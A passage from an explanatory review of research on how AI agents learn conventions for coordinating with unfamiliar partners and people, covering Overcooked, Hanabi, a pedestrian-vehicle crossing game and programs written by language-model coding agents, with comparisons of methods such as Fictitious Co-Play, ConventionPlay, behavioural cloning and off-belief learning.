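The people's behaviour often did not clearly match any one of the eight conventions. In 5,000 situations from their play with the agent, a classifier assigned one convention a probability above 50% in only 2,349. In half of those, it was the convention that plain self-play had found. Nobody followed a single convention throughout. The agent did well even though none of its conventions exactly matched its partners' behaviour, so a varied population can help even when it does not contain the partner's convention. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the result partly to the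 wider range of situations in which the agent had practised.

Each team trains largely by self-play, so the population should contain several near-equilibria. The agent learns what each team does in a given situation, but its training doesn't require it to work out why those actions fit together.

### Separating the task from the partner

A cook who changes colleagues still knows how to make soup. An agent with a single network for everything may have to relearn part of the task when its partner changes, and part of the partner's habits when the task changes. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divide the network to avoid this. One module represents the task and is the same for every partner. Each partner also has its own module. The agent gives action *a* a probability proportional to

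> task(*a*) × partner(*a*),

where each factor is the probability that one of the modules gives to *a*.

The modules could divide the work in many ways and still produce the same behaviour, so training adds a penalty that pushes the task module towards the agent's average behaviour across all its partners. Suppose two players have to choose the same one of four options. In one situation only option 1 earns a reward, so the agent chooses it with every partner, and the task module gives it a probability of 1. In another situation options 2 and 4 both earn a reward, and half the partners use option 2 while the other half use option 4. The task module gives each option a probability of ½, and the module for a partner who uses option 2 shifts the agent's choice to option 2.

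When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module. The task module already encodes that options 1 and 3 are useless in the second situation, so the agent only has to learn whether this partner uses 2 or 4.

The task module comes closer to representing several solutions than a network that only recognises partners does, because it separates choices that the task dictates from those that vary between partners. But it learns this separation from the partners it has played with. If they had all used option 2, it would treat option 2 as a requirement of the task, and the agent would start by expecting option 2 even from a partner who used option 4. An equilibrium learner could infer from the payoffs that option 4 also works.

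Shih and colleagues first tested whether people carry conventions into new tasks. In each of three situations, 23 pairs tried five times to match, then they moved to three new situations. Two of the new situations had two good options each. Pairs matched on the first try much more often when an earlier situation had the same two good options than when the set had changed.

They tested agents for the same kind of transfer in a matching game and in a task where two players arrange coloured blocks. They changed the task, retrained the task module with half of the old partners, and combined it with the stored modules for the other half. The agent did better with this second half than a similar divided network trained without the penalty, although they had not practised the new task together.

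The new tasks favoured this method. In the matching game, Shih and colleagues changed only the situations with one good option and left those with two unchanged. They also programmed the partners to keep their conventions wherever the payoffs stayed the same. In effect, the agent had to learn the new parts of the task without forgetting its partners' old habits. In a small version of Hanabi, they tested new partners but not new tasks.

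Their model assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about its choices in others. The model therefore leaves out the links between situations that give an equilibrium learner its advantage, as does the example of the country with ten unconnected kinds of junction.

### Probing and steering a partner

If a partner knows more than one convention, an agent that adapts to whatever the partner does first can get stuck with a poor one that both could have abandoned. Stone and Sarit Kraus studied an early example, in which a knowledgeable agent takes turns choosing options with a teammate that always picks whichever has given the best rewards so far. Choosing a less rewarding option can be worthwhile for the knowledgeable agent if the teammate learns from the result. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) extended this idea to agents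 that try to steer a teammate towards the best joint result.

Trying to lead a partner to a better convention can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose the partner follows a convention worth 1 per round, another is worth 2, and 20 rounds remain. If the agent follows the partner, it earns 20. If it tries the better convention for one round, it earns 0 in that round. With probability *p*, the partner then switches and the pair earn 2 in each of the other 19 rounds. Otherwise the agent gives up and they earn 1 in each. The expected total is 19(1 + *p*), which is more than 20 if *p* is above 1/19, or about 5 per cent.

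In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train agents to work out a new partner's convention during play. They point out that the partners in methods such as Fictitious Co-Play each stick to one convention, so an agent that trains with them learns only to follow.

ConventionPlay begins by training 30 or 40 agents through self-play and sorting them into conventions. It pairs every agent with every other and records the scores in a table called the cross-play matrix. With two drivers who keep left and two who keep right, the rows for the left-hand drivers are (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rows for the right-hand drivers are (0, 0, 1, 1). A standard clustering method groups agents with similar rows. The alternative, matrix factorisation, looks for numbers that reproduce each score in the table as

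> *Xᵢⱼ* ≈ Σ *Zᵢ꜀* *W꜀* *Zⱼ꜀*, summed over the conventions *c*.

*Zᵢ꜀* is the degree to which agent *i* belongs to convention *c*, and *W꜀* is the score when two followers of that convention meet. In the driving example, each driver belongs fully to one convention, and both values of *W* are 1.

The factorisation assumes that two agents with the same convention are compatible. This assumption fails when partners have to take different roles, such as when one person calls back and the other waits. Both methods also need the designer to specify the number of conventions.

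The remaining training has two stages:

1. Each of a new set of partners learns to adapt to at least two of the conventions, but never to all of them.
2. The final agent trains with both the original single-convention agents and the adaptable partners.

The final agent can't tell at first which type of partner it has met or which conventions an adaptable partner knows. To score well, it has to try a valuable convention, see whether the partner follows, and give way if not.

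Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In a matrix game, two players try to choose the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds and see each other's last three choices. In a rendezvous task, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, which models a factory, they build an object by one of five routes. Only one player can hold the object at a time, and changing tools takes time, so one should prepare the next tool while the other works.

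The table shows results for versions in which every convention has a different value. Each figure is the score as a percentage of the best achievable with a given partner, averaged over partners. ConventionPlay used clustering for these results.

| Environment and partners | Fictitious Co-Play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, one convention | 95 | 86 |
| Matrix game, trained to adapt | 39 | 81 |
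| Matrix game, hand-coded to adapt | 49 | 51 |
| Rendezvous, one convention | 87 | 97 |
| Rendezvous, trained to adapt | 75 | 91 |
| Rendezvous, hand-coded to adapt | 63 | 78 |
| Task-Relay, one convention | 53 | 63 |
| Task-Relay, trained to adapt | 18 | 67 |
| Task-Relay, hand-coded to adapt | 28 | 68 |

The largest gains were in Task-Relay, where agents that have only learned to follow can get stuck waiting for each other to commit to a route. The advantage depends on some routes being worth more than others. When all the routes were worth the same, the two methods scored 85 and 86 per cent with partners trained to adapt.

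Probing lowers performance when the partner cannot change. With a partner committed to the least valuable action in the matrix game, most older methods matched its choice within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues put the typical loss with such partners at 0 to 5 per cent. The loss in the matrix game was nine points by the measure in the table, which gives more weight to partners with low-value conventions.

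These agents have learned that their current action can affect a partner's next one. Representing an equilibrium requires this, among other things, and the agents in Fictitious Co-Play have little reason to learn it. However, Sriraman and colleagues trained separate agents for each set of payoffs, so a ConventionPlay agent may have learned to try action 7 first without learning that the reason is that it has the highest payoff. They could have tested this by changing the payoffs without retraining the agent, but did not.

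They also did not test partners whose conventions were missing from the training population. The hand-coded partners behaved in unfamiliar ways, but they chose among the same actions, landmarks and routes. A related experiment used a version of the matrix game in which self-play seldom found some of the conventions, so few training partners used them. Giving each discovered convention equal weight in training improved scores by up to 40 per cent when test partners were equally likely to use any of them. However, reweighting cannot help with a convention that self-play never found.

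### New kitchens as well as new partners

All these agents, apart from those of Shih and colleagues, trained and played in the same environment. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues instead trained a single agent by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, an approach called cross-environment cooperation. The agent cooperated better with unfamiliar people, even though it had only played with itself. A habit such as always walking clockwise fails in many kitchens, so varied training may favour more general ways of cooperating.

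Kang and colleagues reran this method alongside Fictitious Co-Play and their own method, which trains an agent with partners that avoid certain states. The table shows average Overcooked scores when agents from different runs of the same method play together.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment self-play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
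| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Varied kitchens were a poor substitute for varied partners in two of the four layouts. In a study with 40 human participants, state blocking also had the highest scores, and participants collided with its agents less often than with the others.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two sources of variety. They trained partners by self-play in many generated kitchens, saved copies of them at early, middle and late stages, and trained a new agent with these copies, again in many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state. That state depends partly on the partner's next move, so the task encourages the agent to keep track of its partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this task.

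Zhang and colleagues first used a simple foraging game in which two agents must choose the same goal out of two. When both the goal locations and the partner were new, the agent trained by cross-environment self-play scored about half as much as the combined method. It did well when only the locations were new, so its difficulty was with the partner. Training in many environments had not stopped separate runs from settling on different conventions.

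Zhang and colleagues compared the combined method with older ones in five standard Overcooked kitchens. The combined method had the highest average cross-play score, although it had not trained in any of the five kitchens and most of the older methods had trained in the one where they were tested. The researchers then recruited 73 people to play one game with each of six kinds of agent, in one of two kitchens. Teams with the combined method's agents scored significantly higher than all the others in both kitchens, and participants rated these agents as more adaptable and less frustrating.

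This is good evidence that the agents can generalise to new layouts and new people together, but weaker evidence that they can generalise to new games. In Zhang and colleagues' formal description, all the kitchens share the same rules and rewards and differ only in how a game starts. The agents faced unfamiliar states of a familiar game, and none had to work out what a group would do after the payoffs changed.

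Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict from the agent's internal network activity whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on, and for human partners its estimates loosely matched how much experience they reported. The agent used this information in situations such as choosing between two pots. It could add an onion to a nearby pot, which would still need one more, or walk to a different pot and complete it. It tended to use the nearby pot with a skilled partner, apparently relying on them to add the last onion, and to complete the other pot with a novice.

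This is a sensible best response to a type of partner, and it works with people the agent has never met. But Zhang and colleagues found that the network captures a partner's broad skill more than their intentions, and two equally skilled cooks can still walk round the kitchen in opposite directions.

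## How much of a human convention imitation captures

Agents that train without human data can learn to tell a skilled partner from a novice, but they cannot learn which conventions people share. Recordings of people contain some of that information. How much of it an agent learns by imitation depends on how often a convention comes up and on whether the agent also practises the game.

### Self-play agents and people in Overcooked

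Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five Overcooked kitchens. They trained the modelling learner's practice partner on half of each kitchen's recordings, and the clone that stood in for an unfamiliar person on the other half. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action when this happened.

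Self-play agents did poorly with this stand-in, and so did agents that had trained in a small population.

In a second test, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams with the modelling learner outscored teams with either kind of self-play agent in three kitchens, and scored about the same as teams with the better kind in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant when the researchers excluded games in which people were uncooperative, for instance by getting in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play was just short of significant (*p* = 0.06).

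No plain clone played with people in this study, so the direct evidence that a modelling learner beats a clone comes from simulation. Carroll and colleagues also argue for this indirectly, because in some cases the modelling learner and its human partner outscored pairs of people, and a clone typically can't do better than the people it copies.

The self-play agents failed in ways that look like clashing conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on everyone moving in one particular direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during a given part of the task. People had no preferred direction, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one. They would wait for a person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the other.

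These agents may also have lacked practice in the situations that people create. Gessler and colleagues later found that this kind of inexperience is a large part of the problem when separately trained agents meet. An experiment with planning agents, which can work out what to do in any state, helps to separate the two explanations. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step and replanned after seeing its partner's move. It always expected the partner to do its half of the best plan. It did better with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did, but its score fell sharply with the stand-in, apparently because it expected the stand-in to move much faster than it did. A planner that knew exactly how the stand-in would behave did far better with it.

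This is good evidence against assuming that people will play the agent's own equilibrium, though the planners ran in only two kitchens. People may still play a different equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues did not test Lerer and Peysakhovich's learner, which would have used the recordings to choose an equilibrium. In the ring-shaped kitchen, however, that learner might have had no single convention to find. Sarkar and colleagues also found that people there moved between several.

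Using a clone instead of assuming equilibrium creates its own problems. A planner that used the first clone to predict the stand-in could do much worse than one with exact knowledge of the stand-in, because the planner and the stand-in got stuck in loops. Real people also learned an agent's habits during a game and worked around them. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this helped the self-play agents most and made the modelling learner's advantage smaller with people than in simulation. The modelling learner could not learn to take advantage of people's adaptation because its practice partner never adapted.

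People may also want something other than the reward the designer wrote down. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses kitchens that serve tomato soup as well as onion soup, and includes the example of a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which produced mixed soups worth nothing. An equilibrium learner with the official payoffs could misread this person too, because those payoffs don't reflect the aversion to onions, while a clone would at least reproduce that aversion.

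### Cloned Hanabi players as test partners

Testing agents with people is slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use clones of human players instead. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built a standard set of these partners for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, all by players who use the H-Group conventions. They trained clones on these games, then improved them through self-play that kept them close to the original clones, as in the work on Diplomacy and driving.

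The self-play stage greatly improved the clones' play. Before it, the two-player clones averaged about 19 points when playing with copies of themselves and scored 0 in 11 to 18 per cent of games. The three-player clones, which had less data, scored 0 in at least 66 per cent. After self-play, all four clones averaged between 20.9 and 23.0 points and almost never scored 0. Dizdarević and colleagues call the resulting clones human proxies.

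Developers who enter the challenge can use only 3,079 of the games (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three), which favours methods that can learn a convention from little data. The proxies stay on a server, and each entrant registers in advance for a single run of 1,000 games with them, so it is harder to tune an agent to the test partners.

The table shows some of the results from June 2025. Prediction error measures how poorly an agent's policy predicts human players' moves in games the agent has not seen.

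| Method | Human games used | Score, two players | Score, three players | Prediction error, two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Open games | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Self-play with an anchor | Open games | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
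| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| Clone | Open games | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 | 5.00 |

Among the methods limited to the open games, the clone predicted people's moves best but played worst with their proxies. It predicts most moves correctly, but a few wrong ones take it into positions that the records do not cover, and three misplayed cards reduce the score to 0. The modelling learner, which plays a best response to a clone, played well with the proxies although its own moves look very unlike a person's. It scored 19.41 because its moves only have to work well with what people do. With a clone trained on about 54 times as many two-player games, it scored 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the proxies average with each other.

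Off-belief learning, which used no human data, beat every method that used the 1,858 open games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods make poor use of small human datasets.

This result is evidence about people only to the extent that the proxies play like them. In two-player games, the proxies choose the same move as the human player 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the clones they started from. They give hints about as often as people do, and have about as much information about the cards they play. However, these averages would barely change if a proxy had lost a convention that people use once in fifty plays. Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing the proxies with human partners to future work.

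The off-belief score is also puzzling, because level-4 agents average 21.04 with these proxies but only 5.19 with Will-Hanabi, the bot in Chirra and colleagues' tests that follows H-Group conventions. The proxies can respond to the history of a game, so they may adjust to a partner who plays differently. They may also lack some of the conventions that make Will-Hanabi a difficult partner.

### Measuring the work that conventions do

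A score can show that two players coordinate poorly, but not which convention they lack. Fukushima and Puphal use a more direct measure, the convention gap, to study individual situations. Each time a player plays a card, a program uses only the cards in view and what the hints guarantee to calculate the probability that the play will fail. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

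Suppose five cards are played with predicted failure rates of 40, 40, 40, 20 and 60 per cent, and one play fails. The predicted average is 40 per cent and the actual rate is 20 per cent, a gap of +20 percentage points. The players did better than the literal information alone would predict, probably because the hints had some further meaning. A gap does not prove that the players shared a convention, since a partner who tends to point out playable cards will also produce one.

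In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the gap was +26.16 points (95 per cent interval: 24.05 to 28.28). For off-belief agents at level 5, the highest level, it was +21.68. Skill does not explain the difference, because the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points per game and the people 18.52. The open games from Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark gave a similar human gap, +27.62, with almost the same pattern across situations.

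People and agents share most of that pattern. The table compares them in several situations. The last two rows overlap with some of the others because they classify a play by the partner's latest hint rather than by the played card's history.

| Situation in which a player plays a card | Share of human plays | Gap, humans | Gap, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint about it | 29.0% | +40.9 | +40.3 |
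| Right after a rank hint about it | 24.5% | +20.1 | +11.9 |
| After an earlier hint about it | 41.1% | +16.8 | +6.4 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 2.9% | +48.8 | +23.5 |
| Right after a colour hint about a different card | 2.6% | +61.3 | +13.7 |
| Right after a rank hint about a different card | 1.3% | +41.1 | +10.3 |

Humans and agents both treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. The agents learned this convention without any human games, so a learner does not need to imitate people to acquire it. On the conventions they share with the agents, humans were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

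The largest differences come from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Players call one family of these conventions the finesse. In a simplified example, every stack has reached 1, and a player learns from a hint that one of her cards is a 3, which can't be played until a 2 has been. If hints normally mark cards worth playing, this one makes sense only if she already holds that 2. The convention specifies which slot it is in, so she plays it without any direct information about it.

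People played an untouched card immediately after a colour hint about a different card 193 times. Based only on the literal information available, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. Level-5 agents seldom try such plays, and gain little when they do. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief training may be unable to express this kind of hint, because it interprets each past action as if a fixed earlier policy had produced it.

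H-Group teaches the finesse, so the human players did not have to invent it or infer it from other people's games. Even pairs with almost no shared history in the records had a gap of +22.1. The human figures therefore describe people who have had explicit instruction, which is a different way to learn a convention from imitation or equilibrium reasoning.

### The conventions that clones lose

Fukushima and Puphal then tested how much of this pattern survives behavioural cloning. They trained one clone on 1,700 of the open human games and a control clone on the same amount of play by level-5 agents, using the same network and training settings. When each clone played with copies of itself, the human clone scored 0 in every game and the control clone scored 0 in 97 per cent of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with a level-5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's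 plays.

| Situation in which a player plays a card | Gap, humans | Gap, human clone |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a colour hint about it | +51 to +52 | +59.9 |
| Right after a colour hint about a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Right after a rank hint about a different card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | +43.2 | −17.6 |

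The clone reproduced the common convention but not the rare ones. When it played its newest card without having received a hint about that card, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time. It had learned that people sometimes play such cards but not the circumstances in which they do so.

The control clone reproduced its source's pattern well, with a correlation of 0.93 across situations, so the network and the amount of data were adequate for conventions that come up often. The match improved with more data, and a control clone trained on 20,000 games had a gap of +21.22, compared with +21.68 for the agents it copied. The human clone seems to have lost the parts of the convention that come up rarely. Each play of an untouched card depends heavily on the convention, but such plays made up only about 2 per cent of plays in its training games.

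The choice of partner may exaggerate the loss. A level-5 agent almost never uses a hint about one card to mean another, so a human expert who read its hints that way would often be wrong too. But the control clone played with exactly the kind of partner its source was used to. The partner also made a difference in Fukushima and Puphal's own tests, where level-5 agents failed on about 1 per cent of plays that immediately followed a colour hint about the card when another level-5 agent gave the hint, and on 13.3 per cent when a level-1 agent did.

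The researchers argue that the partner alone cannot explain the worst result, because the control clone had a gap of +2.6 on untouched newest cards with the same partner. But the control clone had never learned from players who look for finesses. A fairer test would pair the human clone with a partner who gives finesses. The clones in the study were plain ones trained on small datasets. The proxies in Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark had far more data and a self-play stage, so they may have kept more of the convention.

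It is hard to say how much losing a convention lowers the score. Fukushima and Puphal blocked level-5 agents from playing cards immediately after a colour hint about them. The average score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07, because many of the blocked plays happened a turn later. They also blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap. The drops from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84. The agents' conventions partly substitute for one another, so a clone that loses a single convention might score only slightly lower. The researchers couldn't test this for the finesse, because the agents hardly use it.

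Knowledge of the game might help a learner recover a rare convention. In the example with the 3, a player who understands that hints mark cards worth playing can work out that she probably holds the missing 2. A clone has to see the response enough times to copy it. But the off-belief agents, which trained on the game's own rewards, did not find this convention either, so knowing the payoffs was not enough.

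### Pedestrians and vehicles

Conventions about who goes first are harder to isolate, because the right action depends on speeds and distances that change continuously. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied them in a simple computer game where one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross. Each player can only speed up, slow down or hold a steady speed.

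Both players start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second they spend changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. In a collision, the pedestrian's final score is −150 and the vehicle's is −100. If each player could only go first or give way, the game would be much like the crossing game with the traffic light, which has two stable solutions in pure strategies.

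Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 interactions among 96 people, compared those with high and low combined scores, and described the difference with three principles:

- **Outcome predictability:** it becomes clear early who will cross first.
- **Value alignment:** one player is assertive when the other is accommodating. The researchers express each player's attitude as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and the two angles should add up to about 90°.
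- **Advantage awareness:** the player who starts closer or faster tends to go first. The vehicle also has some priority, because a collision costs it less.

The researchers wrote these principles into instructions for a language model. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. They also trained networks of the same design on the decisions of human players, using either all the interactions or only the more successful ones. The norm-following agent was therefore also a behavioural clone, but of a language model with explicit rules.

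When the agents played one another, none of those cloned from human behaviour did as well as the agent with the norms. The clone trained only on the best interactions did worse than those trained on a wider range. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Cloning is known to do poorly in states that the training data doesn't cover.

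Another 24 people then each played 72 rounds with agents based on four sets of instructions. With the norms, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with basic instructions, 51 per cent higher than with instructions to predict the other player before acting, and 12 per cent higher than with instructions to be cautious. It was also 43 per cent higher than between pairs of people in the first experiment. The clones of people did not take part, but a perfect clone of an average player should do about as well as people do with each other, so the 43 per cent difference is indirect evidence that explicit norms can improve on imitation.

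Some of the improvement may come from extra information, so the comparison does not show that representing norms helped. When the language model was given the principles, it also received running estimates of how uncertain the outcome was and how assertive each player was being, plus a numerical threshold taken from the human data. With the other instructions, it received only positions, speeds and arrival times.

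Yang and colleagues also trained two agents by reinforcement learning against a mixture of the copied policies. One was rewarded mainly for its own score and progress. The other was also rewarded for following the norms, and it achieved both a higher individual score and a higher combined score for the two players. An exact best response to those partners would have the highest possible individual score, so the first agent had presumably not found one, and the additional rewards may have guided training towards better behaviour. The second agent's reward also included a term for the players' joint welfare and doubled the penalty for a likely collision, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the norms either.

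Yang and colleagues write that coordination in such encounters emerges "not through explicit Nash-equilibrium reasoning" but through compatible attitudes towards each other's payoffs. The experiment did not test this claim about how people think, and people's behaviour could still be close to an equilibrium. None of the agents in the study was an equilibrium learner.

One result even fits an equilibrium account well. When copies of the same agent met, versions without advantage awareness consistently scored lower. Two identical agents need a signal for which should go first, and a difference in starting position or speed can serve as one, as a traffic light does. An equilibrium learner could work out from the payoffs that the game has two solutions, but would still have to learn from people that they use this signal to choose between them.

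### Learning when to follow an expert

A learner can also acquire the habit of watching others and keep it after training. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kamal Ndousse and colleagues (2021) placed agents in grid worlds alongside experts. The agents had to visit several goals in a hidden order, which the experts already knew, and lost points for mistakes.

Ndousse and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learners mostly ignored the experts around them. They then penalised trial and error and gave the learners an extra task of predicting what they would see next. These agents learned to follow the experts, and could also use experts as guides in new environments. Agents trained by imitation learning did poorly in the same new environments.

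This suggests that copying fixed actions generalises worse than learning to recognise when other people's actions are informative. But the environment set the hidden order of the goals, which would have been the same if the experts had gone elsewhere. An agent that follows an expert to the next goal has not solved a coordination problem, so the experiment supports flexible social learning in general but provides little evidence about conventions.

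### Which comparisons isolate equilibrium structure

To test whether it helps to treat a convention as an equilibrium, researchers would have to compare learners that differ only in whether they assume each person's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's. The learners would need the same records, rewards, simulator practice and computing power. Most of these experiments change several things at once.

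| Comparison | Main difference besides the treatment of equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Clone and best response to a clone, in Overcooked and Hanabi | The second learner also has rewards and practice in a simulator |
| Clone and off-belief learning, in Hanabi | One has human games, the other has rewards and much more training |
| Joint planner and planner with an exact partner model, in Overcooked | The second planner knows what its partner will do |
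| Clone of people and agent with explicit norms, at the crossing | The second agent's teacher knew the scoring rules and had better information |
| Best response to a clone and self-play with an anchor, in Hanabi | The first has a network without memory, the second a network with memory |

The joint planner shows only the harm done when an agent expects its partner to follow the agent's preferred plan. It is not evidence about a learner that uses records to choose among equilibria.

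The last comparison is the closest to a fair test because both learners had the same open games, rewards and simulator. The modelling learner treated its human partner as fixed, while anchored self-play let every player respond to rewards and to the others, as observationally augmented self-play does. The modelling learner scored higher with two players (19.41 to 12.76) but lower with three (11.89 to 14.03). These scores do not show which assumption works better, because the difference in memory could have affected either result and anchored self-play only approximates an equilibrium.

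All the agents in the Hanabi, Overcooked and crossing experiments also faced the same payoffs in testing as in training. None of these experiments tested whether a learner could predict the new convention when what people wanted changed, which is where knowing the equilibrium should help most.

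## Language models as coordination partners

A language model can read H-Group's published Hanabi conventions, as human players do. An artificial agent can therefore learn a convention from an explanation, as well as by copying behaviour or inferring an equilibrium from that behaviour.

Language models also make it hard to tell copying from inferring. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, which is a kind of imitation learning. But that writing includes highway codes, guides to card games and textbooks on game theory. A model that has learned to imitate people who analyse games can often analyse a new one itself. When two models coordinate the first time they interact, they may have reasoned about the game's equilibria or learned the same habits from similar text.

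### Writing programs for unknown partners

Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs that play cooperative games. Each model worked as a coding agent that could edit files, run code and test its program in the game. It received the rules and rewards but had no access to the game's source code or the internet. Its instructions were to score as highly as possible with partners that other agents would write independently. It couldn't test its program with those partners, so self-play was its only feedback. It had at most two hours to submit a program, which then played without the model's help.

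The table gives average OvercookedV2 scores when programs from separate runs of the same model play together. The second column shows the best cross-play score in each kitchen among the older methods Chirra and colleagues list, such as Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play.

| Kitchen | Best older method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
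| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |

Most of these programs did nearly as well with programs from other runs as with copies of themselves. The gains were largest in the test-time kitchens, where the cooks have to build a code for the recipes as they play.

In Yokai, players look at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. With nine cards and perfect memory, Astra's programs averaged 7.3 in cross-play and Fable's 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play, the best older method. In a version where players can forget what they have seen, the older methods scored almost nothing. Fable's programs averaged 6.9 and Astra's 6.5, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

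Programs written by different models also worked together. In every kitchen and every version of Yokai, pairings among the four strongest models scored higher in cross-play than the older methods, and Astra and Fable tended to make the best pair. Weaker models did much worse. In the simple test-time kitchen, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged only 8 in cross-play.

Chirra and colleagues then designed two new kitchens, which the models could not have read about. In the first, ordinary self-play agents averaged 90 with their training partners and 31 with agents from other runs, while Astra's programs averaged 74 and 66. In the second, the self-play agents averaged 80 and 36, and Astra's programs averaged 81 and 77. The new kitchens used the same rules, so this is evidence of generalisation to new layouts and partners within a familiar game.

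The instruction to prepare for strangers mattered. When the researchers asked for cross-play, more capable models achieved higher cross-play scores. When the researchers instead asked for the highest possible self-play score, more capable models achieved higher self-play scores, but their scores dropped more when their programs played with programs from other runs. A model has the same pretraining in both cases, so shared habits alone do not make its programs compatible. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers picked the final program by its score when they asked for self-play, but let the model pick it when they asked for cross-play.

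### Programs that consider several conventions

Some of these programs explicitly treat a convention as one of several possibilities. In one of Fable's programs for the test-time kitchens, the cook who cannot see the recipe has 17 hypotheses about what the partner's position and direction might mean, including that they mean nothing. The program tracks how these signals change around each delivery, raises the probability of the hypotheses that fit, and cooks accordingly.

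One of Astra's programs does something similar for the informed cook. It keeps probabilities for how the partner reads different arrangements of markers, updates them when the partner starts a dish, and chooses the arrangement most likely to result in the right soup. Another of Fable's programs changes its signal if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the partner adds the wrong ingredient.

The agent in the narrow corridor made the same calculation when it met somebody who kept right. Here, however, the language model worked out the candidate conventions from the rules of the game, as an equilibrium learner would, instead of getting them from practice partners. But its candidates are ways of reading a signal, and the program does not check which would be stable for both cooks.

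The list can also be incomplete. Fable built several imaginary partners to test one of its programs, according to the notes it kept while working. One partner, which signalled by the number of markers, was still incompatible with the program after two revisions.

### Following written conventions in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave some of the coding agents H-Group's description of its first level of conventions, with worked examples. The models had to turn this text into a program that would follow the conventions in any position. The table shows how the description affected average two-player scores for three of the models.

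| Model | Written conventions | With itself | With other runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 13.82 | 13.19 | 4.88 | 1.80 |
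| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 1.54 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.28 |

Will-Hanabi is a bot that follows the written conventions, and it scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Fable's programs, given the same conventions, scored almost as much with the bot. The best off-belief agents scored 5.56 with Will-Hanabi. A written description was therefore enough for a strong model to join an unfamiliar partner's convention without seeing any recorded games.

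Luna's programs got worse with every kind of partner. Conventions help only if a player applies them correctly, and a program that misreads hints can quickly lose all its lives.

The conventions did not clearly help with the bots trained on human games. Fable's average fell slightly and Astra's rose slightly. The people in those games used H-Group conventions too, but the first level covers only the basics, and the bots may have lost some conventions in training. Will-Hanabi is an easier test in this respect, because its programmer worked from the same rulebook.

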